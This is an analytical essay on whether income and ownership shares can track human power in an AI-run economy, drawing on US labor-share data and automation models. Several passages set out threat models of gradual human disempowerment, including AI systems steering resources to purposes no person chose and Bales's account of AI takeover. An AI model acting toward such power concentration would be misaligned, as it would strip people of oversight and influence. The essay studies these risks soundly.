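# Do human shares of income, wealth and capital ownership measure human power in an economy run by AI?

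## What do these shares record, and what would it mean to lose leverage?

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. Economists have long used this split to study how workers and owners divide what an economy produces. More recently, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that people may lose their influence over the economy and the state if AI systems come to do most of the work, and that a falling labor share or a falling human share of ownership might be a sign of that loss. Whether these shares can show such a loss depends on what statisticians include in them and on what one means by power.

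### A small economy

Suppose a country produces goods and services worth 100 in a year. Its people receive 60 for their work, and the owners of its firms, land and machines receive 40. The labor share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. The country's productive assets (firms, equipment, software, data centers and land, but not owner-occupied homes) are worth 400. Households own 300 of this, directly or through funds and pensions, and the government and foreigners own the rest. The household ownership share is 75%.

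The 100 is income, a flow over a year, while the 400 is a stock, valued at a single date. A person's wealth, or net worth, is the value of everything they own minus their debts. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter for the international manual of national accounting, does not count skills as assets. A surgeon's training therefore brings in income every year but appears on no standard balance sheet. If machines made that training worthless tomorrow, the surgeon's measured wealth would not change.

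As the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Estimating the US labor share*, the 60 includes benefits as well as wages, and the pay of chief executives as well as cleaners, so it doesn't measure inequality between workers. Part of it is also a guess, because a self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and nobody observes the split. The bureau's quarterly series assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption produced an estimate of their labor income so high that it implied a negative return on their assets. The labor share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from total income. If 10 of the 100 replaces worn-out equipment, workers receive 60 out of a net 90, or 67%.

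If the economy now grows to 1,000 and total pay rises to 100, the labor share drops from 60% to 10%, yet workers together earn two-thirds more than before. The other 900 goes to owners, and in this country most owners are households. A falling labor share therefore does not by itself show that people have become poorer, or that income has gone to anyone other than people. But people now get a larger share of their income from what they own, so much depends on what their ownership amounts to.

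### What owning can mean

Owning something can mean receiving the income from it, holding legal title to it, or deciding how to use it. A household has all three rights over its bicycle, but the rights over a data center are often divided among different parties. A pension fund's members may receive much of the income, a leasing company may hold the title, and the managers of a cloud computing firm may decide which jobs the machines run. The managers may leave that decision to an AI system.

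National accountants separate the first two senses. In the UN Statistics Division's draft, the legal owner is whoever the law entitles to an asset's benefits, and the economic owner is whoever can claim the benefits of using it by accepting the risks. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), a legal owner who is not also the economic owner has passed on the risks in return for agreed payments. Where the two differ, with leases as the standard case, the accounts generally treat the economic owner as the owner.

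Neither definition depends on who makes the decisions. Philosophers and lawyers give more weight to that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes property as the rules that govern access to and control of resources. Control rights, which are rights to decide how an asset is used, are therefore distinct from the right to its income. The same distinction separates AI-held capital, over which an AI system itself has legal title or sole practical possession, from AI-managed capital, which people or institutions own while an AI system decides how it is used. A statistician could correctly record an AI-managed asset as wholly owned by households even if no person had made a decision about it for years.

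### Leverage

Leverage is the power to get something from others because they would lose by one's refusal to cooperate. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea a compact form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it is empty to call someone powerful without adding over whom, because power belongs to a relation and not to a person. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

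P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. AI that can do workers' jobs gives their employer an alternative, so the workers' power shrinks even if their skill, effort and current pay are unchanged. Emerson also left wealth out of the general theory because a possession that matters a lot in one relation may not matter in another, which makes it harder to infer power from a share of income.

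A group's pay can understate or overstate its leverage. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, the political scientist Frances Fox Piven pointed out that when maids and nannies stop work, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may be unable to work either. To use invented numbers, nannies might earn 1 of the 60 in wages, while their absence would reduce output by 8. Their withdrawal loss, the fraction of output that would disappear if they withheld everything they contribute, would then be eight times their share of output. A group that earned 20 but that employers could replace within a week would have less leverage than its pay suggests.

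People can withhold their spending as well as their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP. Consumers have money mainly because they do useful work, so people who lose their wages also lose much of their power to boycott. A boycott also does less harm to a seller whose customers are mostly automated firms. Owners can use control rights to close a plant or refuse to sell land for a data center, as long as courts and police back them. Voters can remove officials, as long as officials who lose elections still leave office. People can also use force or refuse to use it, and a government struggles to enforce its decisions when soldiers and police will not follow orders. Wages and profits imperfectly reflect some of this leverage, but income and ownership statistics do not measure votes or force.

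Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, sorts human leverage into two kinds and adds them up. One is dependence: the fraction of its output that the AI side would lose without what people supply. The other is the cost that people could impose if bargaining failed, again as a fraction of what the AI side can produce. Suppose the AI does not care about people at all. Then it will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

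share people need < dependence + cost they can impose

where the left side is the share of resources that would make people as well off as before. If people need 20%, and the two kinds of leverage are worth 15% and 10%, there is room for such a bargain. If dependence falls to 5%, there is none. Where AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni's other party is the people who control it, and the arithmetic is the same.

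Growth has two opposing effects on this condition. It can lower the share people need, since each unit of resources does more for them. It also weakens threats, because the ability to destroy 10 units is worth 10% of an economy of 100 units but only 1% of an economy of 1,000. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that the AI side depends less on people as AI becomes more capable, and new tasks for people could sustain that dependence. Another result is that if several identical groups can supply an input, however much the AI side needs it, they undercut one another and each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. Being needed as a species therefore does little for people whom other people can replace, unless they act together.

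### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues build a larger argument on this kind of dependence. They define gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. They argue that these institutions now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that the institutions depend on people. Firms need capable workers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them. This dependence helps keep institutions serving people without anyone intending it.

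AI removes the second support and weakens the first, since a strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute for the workers. Competition further reduces people's leverage, because firms and states that keep people in every decision lose ground to those that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the proceeds on shaping law and opinion in their favor. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying an instruction.

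The argument is plausible about the direction of the effect but much less certain about its size. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has seen these institutions run without human participation. They use this to explain why people overlook the second support, the need for that participation, but it also means nobody knows how much of institutions' good conduct this need explains. The need also guarantees less than one might think. Slave economies depended heavily on slaves, who were not free to withhold their work, and treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues note that states which relied on their people have still committed genocide. In their account, dependence only limits how badly a system can treat people before it collapses.

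*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI-run companies would accumulate a large part of the economy. It argues that the returns from automation will flow somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for disempowerment will have to be political. On this view, people can still vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this relies on the state just as the state, too, stops needing its citizens' work and taxes. The two sides disagree about whether votes keep their force when voters have nothing else to withhold, and calculating income shares cannot settle that question.

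### Richer but steering less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep or increase their wealth but lose influence over what the economy does. For example, if the small economy described earlier grew to 1,000, people might receive 300 through dividends, public transfers and some remaining wages, three times what they had, while AI systems directed the other 700 into computing infrastructure for purposes that no person chose. In the absolute case, people cannot secure basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that human life requires. Entertainment could still be nearly free, so a general price index might not show that food and housing had become unaffordable.

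In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions also apply to a slow loss of power. People suffer incapacitation when they cannot build a decent life, disenfranchisement when they have no influence over the course of civilization, and domination when someone holds illegitimate power over them. Relative disempowerment is close to disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment includes both. Income adjusted for the price of necessities would measure incapacitation fairly well but could miss disenfranchisement and domination completely.

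Ownership figures could miss them too. In the draft UN chapter, accountants assign income and assets to units that can own things in their own right and are legally answerable for their decisions. An AI system without legal standing does not fit that description, so accountants would book the 700 to companies, and households would still hold the companies' shares. The household ownership share could therefore stay at 75% throughout a relative disempowerment.

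### Three tests for a proxy of power

A share is a good proxy for human power if it falls when power falls, stays the same when power stays the same, and falls early enough to serve as a warning. It can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

By the first test, the labor share would stop tracking workers' leverage if a law forced firms to keep paying staff whom AI had made redundant. Wages would still be 60 and the labor share 60%, but employers would lose nothing if those staff walked out.

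The second concerns false alarms. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of labor income, counting AI's earnings as labor income too. As AI takes over the work, this share goes to zero, and the paper concludes that human economic power has collapsed. But that conclusion follows mostly from the definition. The measure would also fall to zero in a country where every citizen held equal voting shares in the AI companies and those votes really bound the managers. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises a similar objection to figures on AI adoption, because people who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything that matters.

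Timing is the hardest of the three to satisfy. A warning is in time only if people still have the leverage to act on it. Mohseni argues that commitments about how AI will treat people later are most likely to work if people secure them while they can still bargain. Wages may be a poor warning that people are about to lose that leverage. In an illustrative path by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Publication delays make the problem worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual labor share series, which treats the self-employed more carefully than the quarterly one, came out about 16 months after the end of the year it described.

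## What does the labor share show now, and has AI lowered it?

The bureau's quarterly series appears much sooner, about five weeks after the quarter ends. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in US businesses outside farming received 53.0% of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). It fell about 2 points in the four decades to 2000 and about 11 points in the 26 years since. If workers had received 63.9% of the same output in 2026, their pay would have been about a fifth higher.

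The labor share fell in the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and recovered each time, according to the economist Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist. He expected the same after 2000, but the share did not recover. Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%, so well over half of the 11-point fall happened before AI could do much of anyone's job.

### How the bureau calculates it

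The bureau divides what businesses pay for labor by the value of what they produce. The sector it covers accounts for about 76% of US GDP. It excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, whose output includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Pay includes employers' payroll taxes and the estimate for the self-employed described earlier, but nothing for unpaid relatives who help in a family business.

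Small gaps between growth rates are enough to move a ratio like this:

growth of labor share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour − growth of output prices

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5%, output per hour rose 2.1% and the prices of what businesses produced rose 4.1%. Because pay rose less than output per hour and prices combined, the labor share fell by about 1.7%, or 0.9 percentage points. Hourly pay still rose 1.0% after consumer price inflation, but this was less than the rise in output per hour.

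Rising prices accounted for much of the fall in the labor share in 2026. In the second quarter, output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while labor cost per unit of output rose at 1.9%. Oil drove inflation that spring and summer, as Roytburg noted in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026). When oil becomes more expensive, oil producers' revenue jumps while their wage bill hardly changes, so an oil shock can push the labor share down for a while even if no employer needs fewer workers.

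Revisions to the labor share are nearly as large as its quarterly changes. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site. In June the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered it to 53.7%. For the second quarter the bureau published 52.9% in August and 52.8% in September, each a record low at the time. The national accountants then revised their data back to 2021, as they do each year, and the bureau's new indexes imply about 54.0% for the first quarter and 53.4% for the second. The new second-quarter figure replaces the widely quoted 52.8%, which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, still used in a speech a week after the new release. The third-quarter figure is also preliminary and is due to be revised on December 8. A single quarter is therefore weak early evidence of lost leverage.

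### The same pay, four different shares

In December 2026, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

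The gap between 49.6% and 53.0% comes from definitions. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, tabulates the US accounts for 2019, when employees received $11,448 billion. Dividing that one sum by different totals from the same table gives very different shares:

| Income in the denominator, 2019 | $ billion | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | 21,521 | 53% |
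| GDP without the income of the self-employed or taxes on production | 18,487 | 62% |
| National income after depreciation | 18,281 | 63% |
| National income after depreciation, without the income of the self-employed or taxes on production | 15,247 | 75% |

The first row uses the same method as the 49.6% figure. It counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay for work, which Karabarbounis considers the least satisfactory choice. It also keeps sales taxes and import duties in the denominator, so higher tariffs would lower the measure even if every firm divided its revenue as before. The claim that less than half goes to workers is true only with these definitions. But the measure doesn't require guessing how much self-employment income is pay for work, so its drop from 53% to under 50% in seven years suggests that the recent decline is real.

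The second row leaves the self-employed out of the denominator, which assumes that their income splits between work and property in the same proportion as everyone else's. Karabarbounis prefers this to the bureau's assumption of equal hourly pay. Many people accept lower earnings to be their own boss, and there is little reason to expect a workshop's technology to change when its owner incorporates it. The choice affects the trend as well as the level. Karabarbounis tracks six versions of the US labor share and finds that all of them fell between 1946 and 2022, by 4.5 to 9.3 points. The version closest to the bureau's fell the most. The equal-split version fell 6.5 points, and a version for corporations alone, which avoids the problem of the self-employed, fell 7.2.

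Owners can also relabel their pay. A dentist who incorporates a practice may take earnings as profit instead of salary if the tax law favors it. The labor share then falls, even though the dentist does the same work for the same money. In the speech mentioned above, Barr said that changes in how income is assigned to labor and capital explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

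Economists disagree more about how to treat housing and depreciation. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation and found that the long-run rise in capital's share came entirely from housing. That weakens the claim that employers squeezed workers, because much of this income is the estimated rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Karabarbounis replies that depreciation is also an estimate, and that it does use up resources. In Karabarbounis's data, leaving out housing produces the smallest decline in the labor share since 1946, but from 1996 to 2022 the labor share without housing fell by 2.0 points per decade, slightly faster than the share with it. The bureau's series already leaves out owner-occupied housing, and it fell too. Rognlie's finding is therefore a good reason to doubt a century-long shift from labor to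 business owners, but a weaker reason to doubt the fall since 2000.

Counting government, by contrast, raises the labor share, because accountants assume that public services earn no profit and so measure their output as pay plus depreciation.

### Sixty percent, and the rest of the world

Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labor share as roughly stable at about 60%. This is higher than the 53% given above, but it is consistent with data for the whole economy. The Penn World Table, a database that covers many countries from 1950, includes government and divides self-employment income and taxes on production between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income. By this measure, the US share stayed between roughly 58% and 66% up to 2019. It looks flat on a chart that runs from zero to 100, but it did decline, and the data stop before the steep drop of the 2020s.

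Karabarbounis uses the same database to compare countries and finds that the labor share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including Germany, Japan, China, India and Mexico, and rose only in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. The median fall was 6.7 points across 27 countries with data from 1980 to 2019, and 2.5 points across 57 countries since 1995. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (September 2024 update) estimated that the worldwide share fell another 0.6 of a point between 2019 and 2022 and then held steady. The US decline since the pandemic therefore looks unusual compared with its longer decline, which is in line with other countries.

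### What could have lowered it

Karabarbounis derives the labor share from the choices of a firm that maximizes its profit:

labor share = 1/(μθ) × [1 − α^σ × (A/(μR))^(σ−1)]

Here μ is the firm's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit. θ compares what one more worker adds to revenue with what the firm pays that worker. In the bracket, α is the weight of capital in production, A is the efficiency of machines, R is the cost of using them, and σ measures how easily the firm can swap machines for workers.

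If σ equals 1, the bracket reduces to 1 − α however good or cheap machines become. If α is 0.35 and μ and θ are both 1, workers receive 65%. If the firm gains enough power over its customers to raise μ to 1.1, workers receive 59%. If it also gains enough power over its workers to pay them about a tenth less than they add, raising θ to 1.1, they receive 54%. These numbers are invented, but they produce a fall nearly as large as the US fall since 2000 without any change in technology.

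Automation affects the labor share through the bracket. Better or cheaper machines lower the share when σ is above 1 and raise it when σ is below 1. Machines can also become able to do tasks that only people could do before, and many economists now model automation this way. Karabarbounis thinks technological causes like these are the most plausible, but grants that not all economists agree. The case for them rests on how widespread the decline is. The labor share fell in 16 of 20 US industries between 1987–2003 and 2005–2021, by about 12 points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade, and practically none of the national fall came from growth in industries that always paid labor a smaller share. The share has also fallen in countries as different as India and the United States, which is unlikely to have happened for unrelated reasons, and new technology reaches them all. But it also fell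 by 5 points in US health care and 6 in education, where it is harder to identify machines that took over people's work. Taylor also notes that some researchers use the falling labor share to measure automation. Their estimates therefore cannot serve as separate evidence that automation caused the fall.

A second possibility is that a few dominant firms have grown at the expense of the rest. A rising share of business takes place at large firms that pay out less of their income to workers and may be able to charge higher markups. Taylor adds that software and other digital products cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so their sellers must price well above that cost to recover what they spent on development. Profits fit this account, since Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that corporate margins had reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Phillips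 quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations moved to a higher level after the pandemic. If firms had simply bought more machines and earned a normal return on them, that rate should not have risen. High returns suggest markups or low pay, although returns can also look higher than they are when a firm's know-how and brands are not counted among its assets.

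Trade can explain some of the fall in labor's share of income in manufacturing, where US firms moved labor-intensive work abroad. It explains less of the fall in restaurants, construction and hospitals, which compete little with imports. If the work had simply moved to poorer countries, we would also expect labor's share to rise there, but it fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers focus on workers' bargaining power. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), they argued that American workers once captured part of their employers' profits through unions and other pressure, but have since lost much of this ability. They found that wages tend to be lower and profits higher in industries and states where workers have less power. They used unemployment to argue against the dominant-firm explanation. Firms that exploit power over customers restrict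 output, which should reduce employment. But before the pandemic the United States had both low unemployment and low inflation, which makes more sense if workers could no longer press for raises even when jobs were plentiful.

Taylor objects that the decline of American unions cannot have lowered the labor share in Italy or India. That is a fair objection to treating union decline as the sole cause, but it is weaker against a broader loss of worker power, because employers in many countries became able to move production or threaten to. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each cause contributed, because the causes overlap. For example, a firm that can automate a job can also use the threat of automation to hold down pay.

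### Has AI added to the fall?

Daco argued in September 2026 that the productivity gains behind the low labor share largely predate the AI boom. They came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by firms that had taken on too many people after the pandemic. In this view, AI has so far only added to the concentration of income in a few firms.

The productivity figures support this. If AI were doing a large part of what workers used to do, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth since late 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% rate of the previous business cycle, but late 2019 was three years before the release of ChatGPT. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr also saw "relatively little displacement" of workers up to November 2026, and some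 evidence that AI was adding jobs.

Other evidence suggests that AI may already be lowering the labor share. Barr also said that AI already seems to substitute for labor in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers. Indeed Hiring Lab observed in August that for several quarters businesses had produced more with roughly the same hours of work, and it listed early effects of AI among the possible reasons. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already squeezing pay. According to Barr, the labor share fell faster after the pandemic and especially steeply over the past year, just as companies were adopting AI in earnest.

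That timing makes an AI effect possible. The bureau's indexes imply that the labor share was about 54.7% in early 2024. Even if AI caused the entire drop from there to 53.0%, it would account for less than a sixth of the fall since 2000. Its actual contribution is probably smaller, because much of the recent drop came from prices.

AI might also have lowered the labor share without replacing anyone. Roytburg cites net US imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, at an annual rate of $450 billion, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. Servers become obsolete quickly, and the income that firms need to replace them counts as part of gross output. Karabarbounis points out that the shift toward software and computers, which lose value faster than buildings, therefore lowers the labor share. If an economy that produces 100 and pays workers 53 grows to 102,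 and the extra 2 only covers replacing worn-out servers, the labor share falls from 53% to about 52%, though every worker keeps the same job and pay. Profits at companies that sell chips and computing also lower the share when they grow faster than wages elsewhere.

### Less pay, or less needed?

The 11-point loss is large. Profits and returns on capital rose over the same period, so the loss is reasonable evidence that American workers have less bargaining power than in 2000, though it is poor evidence that the economy depends on them less.

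Of the explanations above, only automation directly reduces that need, and only in the tasks that machines take over. If θ rises because unions have shrunk, workers have lost bargaining power because they can no longer act together, but output would fall by just as much as before if they all stayed home. Higher markups hurt workers mainly as customers and don't make them easier to replace. Higher oil prices, faster depreciation and a dentist's choice to take profit instead of salary can all lower the share without weakening anyone's position at work.

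Hours worked are a more direct clue, and they have not fallen. In the bureau's sector, they grew by 0.4% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, while the labor share was falling toward its record low. Employers can need all those hours and still spend a smaller share of their revenue on them. Daco told Roytburg that the labor share could fall below 50%, and Karabarbounis's formula sets no minimum. In the invented example, raising μ and θ from 1.1 to 1.15 would lower the workers' share to 49%, but the economy would be just as unable to run without them as it was at 65%.

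## What happens to the labor share if machines can do all the work?

Employers depend on workers because machines cannot do all the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, with robots for physical work, would end that dependence. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell for the research group Forethought, points out that the labor share falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation and growth once automation is advanced enough. If machines can do whatever people do and vastly outnumber them, the machines' owners collect most of the income. But this forecast does not establish whether wages would fall, and economists dispute several of its assumptions.

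### Why more machines have not squeezed out labor so far

The effect of extra machines on the labor share depends on σ, which in Karabarbounis's formula measured how easily a firm can swap machines for workers. If σ is constant and both inputs earn what they add to output, then

capital income ÷ labor income = c × (machines per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

where c is a constant. Economists call two inputs gross complements if a growing supply of one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. As in that formula, the dividing line is σ = 1.

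In the small economy where workers receive 60 and owners 40, doubling the number of machines per worker halves capital income relative to labor income if σ is 0.5, which raises the labor share to 75%. If σ is 2, the labor share falls to 51%. A hundredfold increase in machines would bring the labor share to 99% if σ is 0.5 and 13% if σ is 2. A low σ describes a bakery where a second oven adds little because the baker is already busy with the first. As ovens multiply, the return on each falls faster than their number rises. This would not happen if the ovens needed no baker.

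Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, follow the standard view that capital and labor have been gross complements. That alone should have pushed the labor share toward 100% as machines accumulated. The labor share did not approach 100% because technology also made each worker more productive, which has much the same effect as adding workers, and because machines kept taking over tasks that people used to do.

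*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, combines both forces. Within any one task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one does the job. Different tasks are complements (σ is 0.5). Suppose machines take over a tenth of workers' tasks and do them for about a third less. Tasks worth 6 of the workers' 60 percentage points of income move to capital. Because those tasks now cost less, buyers spend a smaller fraction of their income on them and a larger fraction on the rest, which returns about 1 point to workers. The labor share falls from 60% to about 55%. It falls further if machines are in short supply and their rental price rises, and less if new tasks for people appear.

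In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labor share drops from 60% to 45%. Average wages still end up higher than they would have been without AI, but wages are 11.5% lower in office, sales, professional and management jobs and 34% higher in all others. They do not assign this scenario a probability.

Complementarity therefore protects workers only while they have tasks of their own. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share approaches 100% even though the tasks are complements, because machines keep taking over more of them. In aggregate data, capital and labor would seem to have turned from complements into substitutes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that σ is contested and may not be a stable quantity. Past estimates come from economies that could not run without people,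 so they are weak evidence about an economy that could.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what happens at the end of this process. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a list of every kind of useful work. People can do each kind, or computers can, or both:

work done = human labor + compute ÷ α

Compute here means computing resources, plus the energy and machinery that robots need. α is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work, and it is infinite for work that no computer can yet do. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit.

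Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows forever. Restrepo suggests energy, food, logistics, science and security as examples. The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays below some limit. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of judges.

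If compute keeps growing, AI eventually works in every bottleneck, though people may go on working beside it, so the two don't specialize in different bottlenecks as countries do when they trade. Suppose machines produce all the energy and people do all the logistics. As compute grows, energy becomes more plentiful, but the number of deliveries stays the same and limits output. At some point, a computer adds more to output by helping with deliveries than by producing more energy.

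From then on, employing a person is worth exactly the compute it saves. If H is the compute that would be needed to replace everyone's work, Q is the compute that the economy has, and all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. In many models of today's economy, labor and capital multiply each other, so that output without workers would be zero. Here they add. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-hungry job they can do. People in supplementary work that remains human earn less than that, because otherwise their employers would automate it. The labor share can therefore be no larger than

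H ÷ (Q + H)

With A equal to 1, H equal to 60 and Q equal to 40, the economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. If Q grows to 940, output reaches 1,000 and the labor share falls to 6%, although workers still receive 60 in total.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 and might reach 10^54 in the very long run. Even at the lowest estimate, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24 operations per second, so compute would have to grow roughly 8,000-fold just to match them. If compute came anywhere near 10^54, the labor share would be too small to measure.

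### Better off than when?

Wages can rise while the labor share falls, as in the small economy that grew to 1,000. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), adding AI raises wages and lowers the labor share whenever σ is between 1 and about 3.

Restrepo goes further and argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they now earn outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

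The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. The argument also applies only to total wages. The wages of people with a given skill drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do, if progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation, but they adjust gradually if a shortage of compute sets it.

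Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published response, doubt that workers would also gain if the economy started from today's partial automation. Using an earlier model, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that with a fixed stock of capital, wages first rise with automation, as the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then fall as people crowd into too few of them. With everything automated, wages are back at the level they would have had with nothing automated, which can be much lower than they were the year before.

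### Is there a limit to how complex human work can be?

Korinek and Suh break jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a frontier that moves up the ranking exponentially.

Their scenarios differ mainly in whether the ranking has a top. If it does, the frontier eventually passes it and nothing remains that only people can do. One argument for a top is that a brain has finite computing power. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks, in reply to the objection that technology has always created new jobs. For example, someone who writes instructions for an AI system has to decide what they want, draft a request, read the result and judge it, all of which people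 did long before AI.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow about as fast as output, some 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Most disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

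In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stand still, so the labor share heads for zero. The collapse comes before the last task falls, because people lose their scarcity value once

capital ÷ labor ≤ automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks

In one example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until about 80% of tasks are automated. They start to fall at around 83% automation and drop by about 85%. At 91% automation, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

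An endless supply of human tasks isn't enough to keep the labor share above zero either. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, if more than 18% of the remaining tasks disappear each year, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep labor scarce, and both wage growth and the labor share go to zero. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing, but output grows faster, so the labor share still goes to zero. At 10%, for instance, their formulas give wage growth of 16% a year and output growth of 18%. They state that the labor share goes to one in this range, but this appears to be a slip, since it contradicts those growth rates. The labor share settles at a positive level only below 9%. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, adds that the pace of automation depends on wages, because the more a human task pays, the more someone can earn by automating it.

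When 10% of income goes to a scarce resource, such as minerals or land, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker is worth only as much as a unit of capital. But the scarcity also stops capital from growing, so the labor share settles above zero. A labor share that stops falling can therefore be a sign that the whole economy has stopped growing.

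Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold back automation in about year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. People in reserved jobs would also lose their leverage if the rule reserving those jobs ended.

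### Would people still pay for people?

Some goods, called human-intrinsic goods, lose much of their value if a machine provides them instead of a person. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for. Live concerts are also human-intrinsic goods, as are perhaps some teaching and care. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector and expects spending to move there as other things become cheap, partly because people want exclusive things that confer status.

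Trammell sets out the argument carefully in the Forethought essay, though he reaches the opposite conclusion. Machines can multiply without limit, while the number of workers can't exceed the number of people. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity again may cut the value of each by more than half. Total spending on these goods then falls relative to spending on concerts, and even a mild preference for human performers can push the labor share toward 100%. Standard models tend to leave out this effect because they treat everything produced as a single good, which excludes the possibility that robots build more robots without human help while their owners still want to hear a human sing.

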